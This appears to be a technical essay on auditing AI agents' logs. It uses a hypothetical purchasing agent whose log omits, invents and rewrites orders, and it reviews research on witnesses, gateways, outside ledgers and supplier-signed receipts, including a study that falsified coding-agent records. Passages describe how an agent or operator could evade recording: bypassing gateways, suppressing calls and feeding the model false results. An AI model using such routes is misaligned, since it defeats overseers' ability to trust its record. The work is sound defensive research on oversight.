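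### Devices that seem to prove completeness

Designers have proposed several ways to detect missing entries. Each detects some omissions, but none detects an action that never enters the scheme.

#### Sequence numbers

A gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry only if the entry was numbered before it disappeared, and the motors were never numbered.

Sardianos and colleagues move the numbering away from the agent. Their design places separate recording programs, called witnesses, at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and task handoffs to other agents. Each witness keeps a running number for each channel. It holds its signing key in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. If number 43 follows number 41 on the tool-call channel, the system can raise an alarm as soon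 as 43 arrives. This detects entries that someone removed or a fault destroyed after the witness numbered them.

If the missing entry is the last on its channel, the gap doesn't appear until another entry arrives. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers cover only channels that have a witness. They also conclude that no defence within a single trust domain (the systems one party controls) works against an adversary who controls part of the logging system, and that the best a designer can do is turn the omission into an inconsistency between domains.

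Agent Flight Recorder has a similar limit. It groups events into epochs of, for example, 100, and each epoch's hash depends on the previous one, so a verifier can detect that a whole epoch is missing. But if someone suppresses an event before it reaches the recorder, the hash chain remains intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that suppression within an epoch cannot be detected from the log alone.

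#### Regular "still running" entries

A harness can write an entry every minute to show that it is still running. If A's log had these entries until 09:50 and then none until 10:04, the auditor would know that logging had stopped for 14 minutes and could ask what the agent did in that time. Such a gap can reveal a crash or a logger that someone switched off, but there would be no gap if the harness was running normally at 09:52 and left out only the motor order.

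Someone outside also has to check that each entry arrives when it is due. Otherwise, A can write the missing entries at 10:04 and give them earlier times. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same weakness in checkpoints, which an operator may publish late, so someone outside has to monitor whether they arrive regularly.

A stronger version adds a running total, such as "4 orders sent so far". Leaving out an order would normally make the total false, so A would have signed a false statement that someone could later use as evidence against it, but the log would still verify. In A's case, the total at 09:53 would be correct because the invented valves offset the missing motors in the count.

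#### Recording the intention before acting

If the harness might crash between sending an order and logging it, the obvious remedy is to log the order first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which each record states whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif argues that an entry written afterwards cannot prove that any check took place beforehand. The format therefore requires high-risk systems to record the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message.

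If A's harness followed this rule and crashed at 09:52, the log would end with an authorised order for 60 motors and no result. The auditor could not tell whether the order went out before the crash, but would know to ask B.

A harness that sends the order without logging the intention leaves neither record. The format also relies on the writer to report the timing honestly. Sharif makes it a violation to label a record "pre-execution" after the action has finished, but whoever writes the record also writes the label. An outside time-stamp can show that the record existed by 09:51, but the auditor needs a separate record of the order to show that the order went out after that.

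The same ambiguity affects whole phases of an agent's work, such as retries and approvals. A log with no approval phase could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. *Auditable Agents* suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treats the question as an open measurement problem. Such markers would help detect a phase that began and was cut short, but not one that the harness never marked.

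#### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, applies a bookkeeping rule to AI systems that generate content and sometimes refuse. The aim is to let outsiders check whether a provider's safeguards really turned requests down. When a request arrives, the system creates a record of the attempt before assessing whether the request is safe. Registering that record with a transparency service is a separate step, which may follow within seconds or in a daily batch. Every registered attempt must have exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated output or an error. Across the whole log,

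$$|\text{ATTEMPT}| = |\text{DENY}| + |\text{GENERATE}| + |\text{ERROR}|$$

The auditor must compare the totals and also match each outcome to its attempt, because an attempt with two outcomes could offset one with none. An attempt without an outcome means the request is still in progress or the log is incomplete. An outcome without an attempt points to an invented outcome or a logging fault.

Firm A's agent placed seven orders for a restricted solvent, and B rejected the first six. The rule would expose a harness that logged all seven attempts but only the one acceptance. If the harness logs only the seventh attempt and its acceptance, the log has one attempt and one outcome, so the totals match and the rule doesn't reveal the six missing orders.

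Attempts and outcomes also match if someone removes an attempt together with its outcome. Kamimura notes that detecting this requires a commitment to the whole set of registered statements, such as the transparency service's own log. No commitment reveals a request that the system never registered. An earlier version of the draft stated that creating the attempt record before the safety assessment "prevents" selective logging. Kamimura has since withdrawn that wording and now claims only that selective logging becomes detectable among registered attempts. The abstract of a related IETF draft, *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, describes such a rule more strongly, as "guaranteeing no selective logging".

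#### A gateway that every action must pass

A gateway is a program that receives every tool call, decides whether to allow it, and logs it before passing it on. If all of the agent's actions go through the gateway, a crash or a faulty harness can no longer keep an action out of the log. The delay is small; *Auditable Agents* reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before they run and writing tamper-evident records of them.

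*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a broad claim for building the record into the control software this way. It describes the evidence for every decision as "complete by construction" and claims that if some records are unavailable, the links between the others show an auditor exactly which are missing. This is plausible for decisions that pass through the architecture. But an action that bypasses it produces no decision record, and the other records may contain no link to that action.

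A's agent could go around a gateway if it held its own password for B's service, had another route to the internet, or had a second copy running elsewhere. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* accepts a gateway's log as evidence of coverage only if every relevant action must pass through the gateway. Even then, it states that anyone testing the claim that "every external action is logged" cannot determine whether some action bypassed every recorded path.

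Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in a trusted execution environment with remote attestation. The hardware would sign a measurement of the gateway program, which an outsider could compare with a published version. The auditor would then no longer have to take A's word that nobody had disabled the recording. An action could still go unrecorded if the attestation key were compromised or if the action used a channel outside the attested program. Kamimura also notes that attestation alone does not establish that a system logged every request.

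Attestation gives good evidence about what the gateway does with the orders it receives. But the agent may have another way to reach B, depending on A's network and who holds the passwords. B could block other routes by accepting only orders that carry the gateway's signature, but the auditor would then rely on B to enforce that rule.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not require an independent writer for any system's logs, so the only record may be the one that the system's own software keeps.

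The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to these dates. Some technical documents still give the earlier dates, including Sharif's draft of 19 August 2026, which gives August 2026 as the start. Providers' separate duty to retain logs, in Article 19, also starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*. A purchasing agent like firm A's may fall outside both duties, since they depend on a system's use or on the product that contains it.

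## A second record kept outside the agent

The argument from two histories works because the auditor has only A's own entries to read. Suppose someone else had also recorded the agent's orders that morning, somewhere A's harness could not write. Let $S(w)$ be that second record in world $w$. A's log is still the same in both worlds, but the second record contains an order for 60 motors in $w_2$ and none in $w_1$, so

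$$R(w_1) = R(w_2), \qquad S(w_1) \neq S(w_2)$$

and the auditor can now give the two worlds different verdicts.

A second writer is anyone who records the same events and whose record the first writer cannot change. The second writer must be placed where the orders pass, but does not need to understand or judge them. If the order for motors took a route the second writer does not watch, $S(w_1)$ and $S(w_2)$ are also the same, and the auditor still cannot tell $w_1$ from $w_2$.

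### Several files from one writer

An agent system usually produces several records of a run that can look independent but are not. The agent's closing report is one of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its log. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But an auditor could not use such a sparse report to find what the log had left out, even if the agent reported reliably.

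A harness can also keep a more detailed log of its own workings. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) adds a monitor that records function calls within the harness. These records can show that the harness never dispatched a command the model requested, or cut off some output before returning it to the model. This helps developers find faults, but it is much less useful to an auditor, because an operator who can change the harness can probably change a monitor built into it.

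*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates logging built into the agent's software from logging that intercepts traffic at its outer boundaries. Only interception can produce a second record written outside the agent, and only if the harness cannot alter that record.

Two records of the same work can disagree without any bad faith. During the experiments in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), the log of the script that launched the test runs listed 48 completed runs in one minute, but the ledger of events showed that none had taken place. A second record also needs enough detail to compare with the first. The ledger was designed to omit the arguments of tool calls that the system declined, so for ten days the researchers could see that a required field was missing from those calls, but not where the model had put the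 value instead.

### Sixteen frameworks and no second writer

In the preprint *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the second-writer principle directly. They first searched the source code of sixteen frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. No framework had one. Three kept an append-only audit log, which a reader could rely on only by trusting the software that wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log.

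They also graded how each framework records a session. Fourteen of the sixteen either kept no durable record or rewrote or deleted their records in normal operation. The other two kept an append-only record with a single writer. None reached the next grade, which requires a second writer outside the framework and a comparison of the two records.

Language models did the grading, and a model from a second vendor also found no framework that met the standard. Two people rechecked 33 other scores from the audit and agreed with 26 (79%), just below the 80% minimum Dai and colleagues had set. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, so it leaves out Claude Code.

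The experiments ran five of the harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen software repair tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

In a separate set of 28 runs, they modified aider to falsify its record while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In the other 14 it added a paragraph, which the model had not written, claiming that the agent had successfully re-run every test. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it detected neither the omissions nor the false entries.

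SWE-agent lost entries without any modification. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, 37 out of 412 in total. In 21 of these cases the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not accept, and in 14 it had used an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The other two are unexplained. SWE-agent sent the model an error message each time but saved neither the call nor the error. The agent therefore appears in the record to have made fewer mistakes than it did, much as A's log shows one accepted solvent order and none of the six refusals.

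### What readers can tell from one record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without a second one. They made altered copies of 115 records from the Claude runs, using a script that left out, changed or added a message. They refined the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Three models and a panel of people then read single copies and said whether each had been altered.

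| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| People (majority of three) | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Gemini's high detection rate is less impressive because it also flagged two in five of the genuine records. The other readers missed at least half of the alterations. Claude's result may be partly due to the test's design, since the script was refined to get past that model. The human readers did worse than Claude, even though the script was not refined to get past them.

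Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply, a difference too small to be useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of 14 honest records but only 8 of 14 with a missing reply. Claude caught the added paragraph in all 14 runs because the paragraph described a test run but the record showed no output from it, which a more careful forger would presumably have added.

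The same models usually named the software fault correctly from the record. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 91% of the Claude runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. But they overrated their evidence. Gemini described 96.2% of its citations as corroborated, though only 41.1% qualified under a mechanical rule based on who had written each passage. For Claude the figures were 86.7% and 68.8%. An auditor who gives A's log to a language model may therefore get a correct account of the morning and an unjustified assurance that the log supports it.

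### Recording at the model boundary and the environment boundary

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues put their second writer at these two points. At the model boundary, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) logs every request the harness sends and every reply the model returns. At the environment boundary, a tracing program logs the processes that start and the files that change. Both logs go into a ledger that accepts new rows but no changes to old ones. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service time-stamps the latest hash. Another program copies the harness's record as it is written, which exposes any later edit to the original.

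*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier recorder built at the same two boundaries. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside an operating system's kernel, to read the agent's decrypted model traffic and follow every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly. It could therefore log the network connection of a script that contacts B directly, which A's harness would miss. On three programming tasks, the recorder slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues used it to explain agents' behaviour and detect attacks, but did not compare its output with the harness's own log.

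*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) likewise takes its evidence from channels that agents cannot manipulate. It logs each tool call and saves the state of a simulated environment before and after the run.

The recorder gives good coverage only if the harness cannot bypass it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also gave the harness and the outside recorder separate database accounts, so that the harness could not insert rows in the recorder's name. Firm A could not copy this arrangement exactly, because its agent has to reach B's service as well as the model. An order is a network message, not a change to a file, so A would need a recorder on that connection too.

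The overhead was modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step, and the ledger kept each version.

### Comparing the two records in both directions

The auditor then reconciles the ledger with the harness's record. In Dai and colleagues' procedure this needs no judgement about what the messages mean.

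1. Recompute the ledger's hash chain, to confirm that its rows have not changed.
2. Split both records into units. A unit is one text from the model, one set of arguments to a tool, or one tool output as the model received it. Each harness has its own file format, so each needs a splitting rule, 15 to 26 lines of code long.
3. Take each unit in the ledger and look for it in the harness's record. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
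4. Take each unit in the harness's record and look for it in the ledger. A unit that is missing from the ledger is an invention or a rewrite.
5. Set aside the units that the harness writes legitimately but never exchanges with the model. A list fixed in advance defines these exemptions by their position or structure. If an exemption depended on wording, a forger could simply use the exempt words.

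Steps 3 and 4 are the auditor's tests for completeness and occurrence. Together, the two searches found 98 of the 115 alterations in the records from the Claude runs. Of the 17 they missed, 15 were in SWE-agent's format, where this test used only the search from ledger to record.

If firm A had kept such a ledger, with a recorder on the connection to B, the comparison would give these results:

| Event | Ledger | A's log | Result |
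|---|---|---|---|
| 200 filters entered as 20 | Order for 200 | Order for 20 | Rewrite found |
| Invented order for valves | Nothing | Order for 500 | Invention found |
| Unlogged order for motors | Order for 60 | Nothing | Omission found |
| Refused order for gaskets | B's refusal | "30 gaskets ordered" | False entry found |
| Six refused solvent orders | Six orders and refusals | Nothing | Six omissions found |
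| Compressors that B failed to save | B's reply "accepted" | "accepted" | Nothing found |

A's rule of logging only accepted orders would permit it to leave out the six solvent orders, so the auditor would have to decide whether the rule is acceptable. The error about the compressors goes undetected because both writers recorded the same mistaken reply.

The coding harnesses store messages word for word, so exact matching works on them. A's log summarises each order in one line, so the auditor would have to match fields such as item, quantity and time, and would probably find more ambiguous matches.

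### How much the ledger found

In the 28 runs in which aider falsified its record, the comparison found every falsehood. The search from ledger to record found the 14 missing replies, and the search from record to ledger found the 14 added paragraphs. This was the easiest test, because Dai and colleagues knew what to look for.

An auditor has to read an unfamiliar record with no clean copy beside it. To come closer to this, they altered 115 records from the DeepSeek runs and checked each one alone. The comparison found 109 of the alterations:

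| Alteration | DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Inventions | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Rewrites | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Total | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |

The false alarms on the DeepSeek records are harder to interpret. The search from record to ledger flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions named before anyone had read them. It flagged one when it used the full list of exemptions.

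Most of the 37 have the same harmless cause. When an agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness saves the output of the last tool call but doesn't send it back to the model, because the run is over. That output never passes through the proxy, so the record contains a unit that the ledger lacks. The researchers had exempted such outputs for cline but had not realised that two other harnesses needed the same exemption. SWE-agent accounted for 27 of the 37 because it saves a closing message of this kind on almost every run. In a few aider records, the check wrongly counted the harness's own error messages as replies from the model.

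The researchers had good reason to extend the exemptions, but they did so after seeing which records the check flagged, so the figure of one in 115 is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new records. Judging by the 37, someone who applies the method to a new harness will probably get many false alarms until they learn how that harness normally behaves.

The GPT-5.5 runs resolve the doubt for the harnesses tested. Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first of these runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search from record to ledger flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search from ledger to record reported missing units in 15 unaltered records, but those units were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

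A check could avoid false alarms simply because it is too lax to detect mismatches. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the check flagged all 199.

They later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The check again flagged no unaltered record, making the total none in 140, and it found 52 of 56 alterations. Their registered scoring script had found only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions because it misread the exported database. The 52 includes all 8, which they found after decoding the export properly. Zero false alarms in 140 fully independent runs would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%, and these runs are not fully independent because they repeat the same fourteen tasks.

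In a further test, a model that knew the checking rules found one weakness. The researchers fixed it, and the model failed against the fixed version.

All of this evidence comes from tasks that lasted seven minutes or less, and a single research team ran every harness and every ledger. A script made the alterations, one per record. Nobody has yet published a comparable test on agents that work for days, or on an operator with a real reason to hide something.

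### When the model receives the same false result

A ledger of model traffic shows what the harness and the model exchanged. If the harness gives the model false information and writes the same thing in its own record, the two records match.

Dai and colleagues built this case on mini-SWE-agent. When a test failed, a small added program replaced the output with a passing result before the model or the record received it. This happened in 11 of 14 runs; the other three had no failing result to replace. The model-side rows of the ledger then also contained the false result.

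When a program ends, it returns an exit code to the operating system, by convention zero for success and another number for failure. The tracing program had logged the real exit code of each test in the environment-side rows. A check of those codes against the record found the false result in all 11 runs and raised no alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

Giving a reader the ledger did not help and sometimes made its answers worse. In two of the altered runs, the software was still broken at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly said so when it had only the harness's record, but changed its answer on both when it also had the ledger, presumably because the ledger's model-side rows seemed to confirm the false result. Two runs are very few, but they illustrate how a second record can make a statement more convincing by repeating it, even when the record merely passed the statement along.

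Firm A could do the same with the gaskets. If its harness gave the model a false acceptance from B, the model-side ledger would match A's false entry, and only a recorder on the connection to B would hold the refusal. If A had prompted the model to request the valves, the model-side ledger would also support the invented order, but the recorder on the connection would show that no order was sent.

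The environment-side record has less detail than the model-side one. It holds a program's exit code but not its output, so it could not reveal a change to the text of the last tool result. The comparison missed one rewrite in the main GPT-5.5 test, and it was a change to that text. The comparison also does not cover prompts that the harness writes, because no outside writer can confirm where they came from.

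### An operator who controls both records

The outside ledger is independent of the harness but not of the operator. The database accounts stop the harness from changing old rows, but whoever owns the database can remove that protection. If firm A runs the ledger on its own machines, an auditor who suspects A's management has two records that management controls. The public time-stamps do not help if A falsifies both records as it writes them.

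The model provider may hold a copy that A cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and replacing the ledger's model-side rows with the provider's copies did not change the comparison's findings. The provider is therefore a full second writer for everything that passes between the harness and the model.

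An auditor could not always rely on getting such copies. The researchers requested the copies within 24 hours of the calls. In the later runs with cline and opencode, which stream their requests, the same provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode. The researchers tested only one provider, and a firm that runs an open model on its own computers has no provider to ask.

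The provider's copy also covers only the model's inputs and outputs. It would include the model's request for 60 motors, but it could not show whether A's harness sent the order or what B replied. An operator who gave the model false results and also falsified the environment-side rows would pass every check described here. To catch that, the auditor needs a record of the order from another organisation, most obviously firm B.

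## Receipts signed by the service that was called

Firm B's service has to read an order before filling it, so B is well placed to act as a second writer. But B, like A, could change its own log before an auditor sees it. When each order arrives, B can instead sign a short statement about it, called a receipt, and hand that over. B then can't change its account later, and A can't forge it.

### One order and its receipt

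The order for 200 filters would go like this:

1. A's agent writes the order, adds a number that it will never use again, signs the message and sends it to B. Call the message $m$ and the one-time number $r$.
2. B checks A's signature and computes the hash of the message, $H(m)$, also called its digest.
3. B acts on the order or refuses it.
4. B signs the digest together with the one-time number, the type of action, the outcome and the time $t$, and returns the result to A:

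$$\rho = \text{Sign}_B\big(H(m),\ r,\ \text{action},\ \text{outcome},\ t\big)$$

5. A's harness checks B's signature, compares the digest and the number with its own copy of the order, and stores the order with the receipt.

If the harness now logs an order for 20 filters, the auditor can hash that order and see that the result differs from the digest B signed. The digest doesn't reveal the true quantity, so the auditor also needs a copy of the original message from A or B, and can use the digest to check whether the copy is genuine.

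The one-time number stops A from using one receipt twice. Without it, two identical orders for 40 boxes of gloves would have the same digest, so A could invent a second order and support it with the receipt for the first.

These links help only if the verifying software checks them. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a verifier for receipts that a receiver issues when it admits a message. Of 2,000 calls, the verifier accepted 500 and rejected 1,500, as the researchers had specified beforehand. In 700 of the calls, the receipt had a valid signature but belonged, for example, to another message or receiver, and the verifier rejected every one for the correct reason. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so the result shows only that their program follows its own rules. Toraman found five programs that failed to do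 this and accepted a date in the thirteenth month.

The auditor must also obtain B's public key from a source that A doesn't control. Otherwise A's harness could generate a key, label it as B's, and sign any number of receipts with it.

### Five statements B might sign

A valid signature shows that B made a statement, and how useful the receipt is depends on what B stated. The table assumes that A signed the order and that the auditor can show that A got the receipt.

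| B signs that | B can no longer deny | A can no longer deny | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order arrived | Receiving this exact order | Sending it | Whether B agreed to it |
| B accepted the order | Agreeing to supply the goods | Knowing that B had agreed | Whether B did anything about it |
| B carried out the order | Claiming to have shipped the goods | Knowing of that claim | Whether the right goods left the warehouse |
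| The order had a given result | Reporting this price or delivery number | Knowing what B reported | Whether the report was true |
| A's log entry is correct | Endorsing A's account | Having given that account | Whether both firms are wrong |

B refused to supply the 30 gaskets, but A logged them as ordered. A receipt showing only that A's request arrived would be authentic and would seem to support A's entry. The auditor needs a receipt that also shows whether B accepted the order, because B would then have signed a refusal.

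A signed receipt establishes who is responsible for an error, even though nobody can detect the error from the receipt. In the compressor example, a signed "accepted" would not reveal that B had failed to save the order. But when the compressors failed to arrive, B could not claim that A had never ordered them.

The strength of B's endorsement of A's entry depends on how B checks the entry. If B's software signs whatever A sends, the endorsement proves only that the entry arrived.

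### Proof of delivery in business messaging

Companies had a standard for signed receipts long before AI agents began placing orders. *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP, Applicability Statement 2 (AS2)* (Moberg and Drummond, 2005) specifies how firms can exchange documents such as orders and invoices over the internet. The sender signs and encrypts a document, gives it an identifier, and requests a signed receipt. The receiver decrypts the document, verifies the signature, and returns a signed notice containing the identifier and a digest of what it received. If that digest matches the one the sender kept, the sender has evidence that the document arrived intact and that the receiver authenticated its source.

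None of this shows that the receiver carried out the document's instructions. AS2 requires a signed receipt even when the receiver cannot process the contents. For example, if B's software could not decrypt an order, the receipt would have the status "processed", followed by an error code for the failed decryption. The receipt for a successful order would have the same status without the error code, so a harness that logged only the word "processed" would record both outcomes identically.

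Even without an error, "processed" covers only the work of the messaging software that unpacks the document. B's messaging software could return a signed "processed" receipt for the gaskets a second before B's credit system refuses the order. The status can also carry a warning that the receiver could not authenticate the sender but continued anyway, because some trading partners agree to sort out such cases afterwards.

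A harness might log an even weaker signal, the status code that HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, attaches to every reply. Moberg and Drummond recommend a success code even if the receiver could not authenticate or decrypt the document. Under Petta's (2026) *AS2 Specification Modernization*, a draft revision of the standard, a receiver that sends its receipt later on a separate connection should return the HTTP code as soon as the last byte arrives, before it has decrypted, verified or stored anything. The entry "B's server returned 200 OK" could therefore be true even if B never managed to read the order.

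"Non-repudiation of receipt" means having evidence strong enough that a receiver cannot credibly deny having received something. Moberg and Drummond describe it as a legal outcome that no message can produce by itself. A has to keep the original order, its identifier and its digest, because the receipt contains too little to reconstruct the order. A must also authenticate the order, preferably by signing it. Otherwise, B's receipt would show that B had received an order but would be weak evidence that A had sent it.

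A weak hash function can also make a receipt unreliable. The 2005 standard recommends SHA-1 and allows MD5. Cryptographers have since produced pairs of different files with the same hash under each function, so a dishonest sender might prepare two orders that match one receipt. Petta's revision requires support for SHA-256 and forbids conforming software from generating the weaker hashes.

### Receipts that the operator signs

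Many designs for AI agents, including Toraman's draft, use "receipt" for a record signed on the operator's side. These records can be useful, but B has no part in making them.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format for recording whether an agent had permission to use a tool. A proxy between the agent and the tool typically issues the receipt, and firm A would run that proxy. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt records "permission, not performance". A's proxy could approve the order for 500 valves and sign a genuine receipt, but the agent might never send the order. Farley also warns that a missing execution receipt does not show that the proxy blocked the action.

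Farley's format has an optional field for outside evidence, such as a fund administrator's statement about data rights. The operator fills in this field, so naming the administrator there proves nothing. Farley tells readers to count the evidence as independent only if

- the named party has signed the claim;
- the reader obtained that party's key from somewhere other than the receipt;
- the reader has grounds to believe that the key is outside the operator's control; and
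- the signature verifies.

A could otherwise create a second key and sign its own corroboration. Even a genuine outside signature in this field covers only the claim about data rights, not the accompanying decision, so A could attach the same signed claim to many receipts. B's receipt for the filters avoids this problem because B signs the digest of that particular order.

In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), the software that enforces policy beside the agent signs each receipt. It also fills in the required fields for the time and for whether the action succeeded. Sahu acknowledges that such a log can contain invented events and omit real ones, so an auditor who suspects A gains little from it.

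Receipts made by the operator work better when the suspect is the language model and not the firm. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent's runtime, which executes its tool calls, creates a receipt for each call with a secret key that the model cannot read. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox and cites a receipt that does not exist, the runtime can detect this. But anyone who can check a receipt holds the same key and can also forge one, so the receipts would not convince an outsider who distrusts A.

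In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) compares seven existing receipt systems and concludes that the receiving service signs in none of them. In most, the agent, its platform, or a gateway run by the operator signs instead. The entry for Signet is doubtful, because it marks receiver-side signing as absent even though Figuera writes that Signet's tool server has held its own key and signed its responses since version 0.4.

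Operators can start signing their own receipts without anyone else's cooperation, but receipts from B require B to change its service. This difference probably helps the self-signed formats spread. Farley reports 11 implementations and more than 10,000 downloads a month.

### How Sello works

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives a call signs the receipt. Sello is meant for an owner whose agent runs on another organisation's machines. Suppose firm A pays a hosting company to run its purchasing agent. Firm A is the owner, and the hosting company is the operator and controls the harness and its log.

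B has to know who the receipt is for, and A doesn't want competitors to read its orders in a public log. Sello solves both problems with the agent's authorization token, a signed credential that the agent shows to each service it calls. The token contains A's public encryption key and may also list the logs that B should use. Anyone can use that key to encrypt a message that only A's private key can decrypt.

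The token contains the key that B uses to encrypt the receipts, and the token's issuer signs its contents, so B would detect a substituted key. If B instead took the key from the agent, the hosting company could supply a different one and leave A unable to read the receipts. Figuera searched existing token standards and found no earlier mechanism that ties an encryption key to a token this way.

When the agent calls, B verifies the token and carries out the request or refuses it. B then writes the body of the receipt, which contains

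- an identifier for the agent, derived from the token;
- the type of action;
- a hash of the request and a hash of the reply;
- a status of "success", "error" or "denied"; and
- the time, according to B.

B encrypts the body for A and signs the result:

$$\text{receipt} = \text{Sign}_B\big(\text{Encrypt}_A(\text{body})\big)$$

The signature also covers a short header that anyone can read. The header identifies B's signing key and the log, and includes a hash of the token as a reference. B sends the receipt to a public log built on a Merkle tree, and the log returns an inclusion proof. Independent witnesses co-sign the tree's root hash.

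To recover its receipts, A hashes its copy of the token and queries each log for entries with that hash as their reference. For every entry, A verifies the inclusion proof and checks that the header names the log that returned the entry. A then finds B's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the body. A doesn't need the hosting company's help at any stage. The registry is a signed file that Figuera calls a stopgap, and A also has to trust whoever keeps it.

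Sello also has a rule for stolen signing keys. A thief with B's key could backdate a forged receipt, so A ignores the time written in the receipt and rejects any receipt that the log added after B revoked the key. Forgeries logged before the revocation still pass.

#### Measured costs and adoption

A complete receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order, because it contains only hashes of the request and reply. In Figuera's tests, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use about 45% of one processor core to create receipts. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

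These figures come from one Apple M2 laptop running a simulated log inside the same program. Figuera did not measure the time needed to reach a real log over a network. The figures suggest the cryptography would not be an obstacle for most services, but they are little evidence of how the system would run at scale.

Figuera reports that no service issues these receipts in 2026 and that services currently have no reason to. He suggests this could change if regulators required the receipts, if payment systems settled only with services that issued them, or if customers paid more for such services.

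#### When the auditor suspects the owner

Sello protects A against its hosting company. It does less for an auditor who suspects A, since only A can decrypt the receipts, and A could claim to have lost its private key. The receipts' headers are public, however, so anyone with the token can count the receipts that B published for it and compare the total with A's log. The totals would still match if the log omitted one order and invented another. Figuera proposes encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well, which would remove the dependence on A, but has not built this.

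### Four tests of Sello

Suppose first that the hosting company's harness edits its own log. It records the 200 filters as 20 and the refused gaskets as ordered, adds an order for valves that was never made, and leaves out the motors. The hash in B's receipt does not match an order for 20 filters, and the receipt for the gaskets has the status "denied". The omitted motor order leaves a receipt from 09:52 with no log entry, and the log entry for valves has no receipt. The hosting company cannot alter B's receipts or forge one for the valves, because it lacks B's key.

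A would learn from the 09:52 receipt that the agent made an unlogged call and that B handled it successfully. A would not learn that the call was an order for motors, because the receipt's body contains only a hash of the request. A would have to ask B for the order, unless B had described it in one of the receipt's optional fields. "Success" would mean only that B's ordering service completed the call, not that B shipped the motors.

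The agent could instead buy the motors from a supplier that doesn't issue receipts. A's search would then find nothing for that order, just as if the agent had been idle. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation of the design. No service has adopted Sello, so this limitation currently applies to every call an agent makes. The agent could also order from B with a different token. B would then issue a receipt under a reference that A doesn't know to search for, and might encrypt it for somebody else.

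Figuera suggests that a chosen group of services could publish regular signals throughout a session, so that a missing signal would alert the owner. The owner could then detect interference with those services, but not an order to a supplier outside the group.

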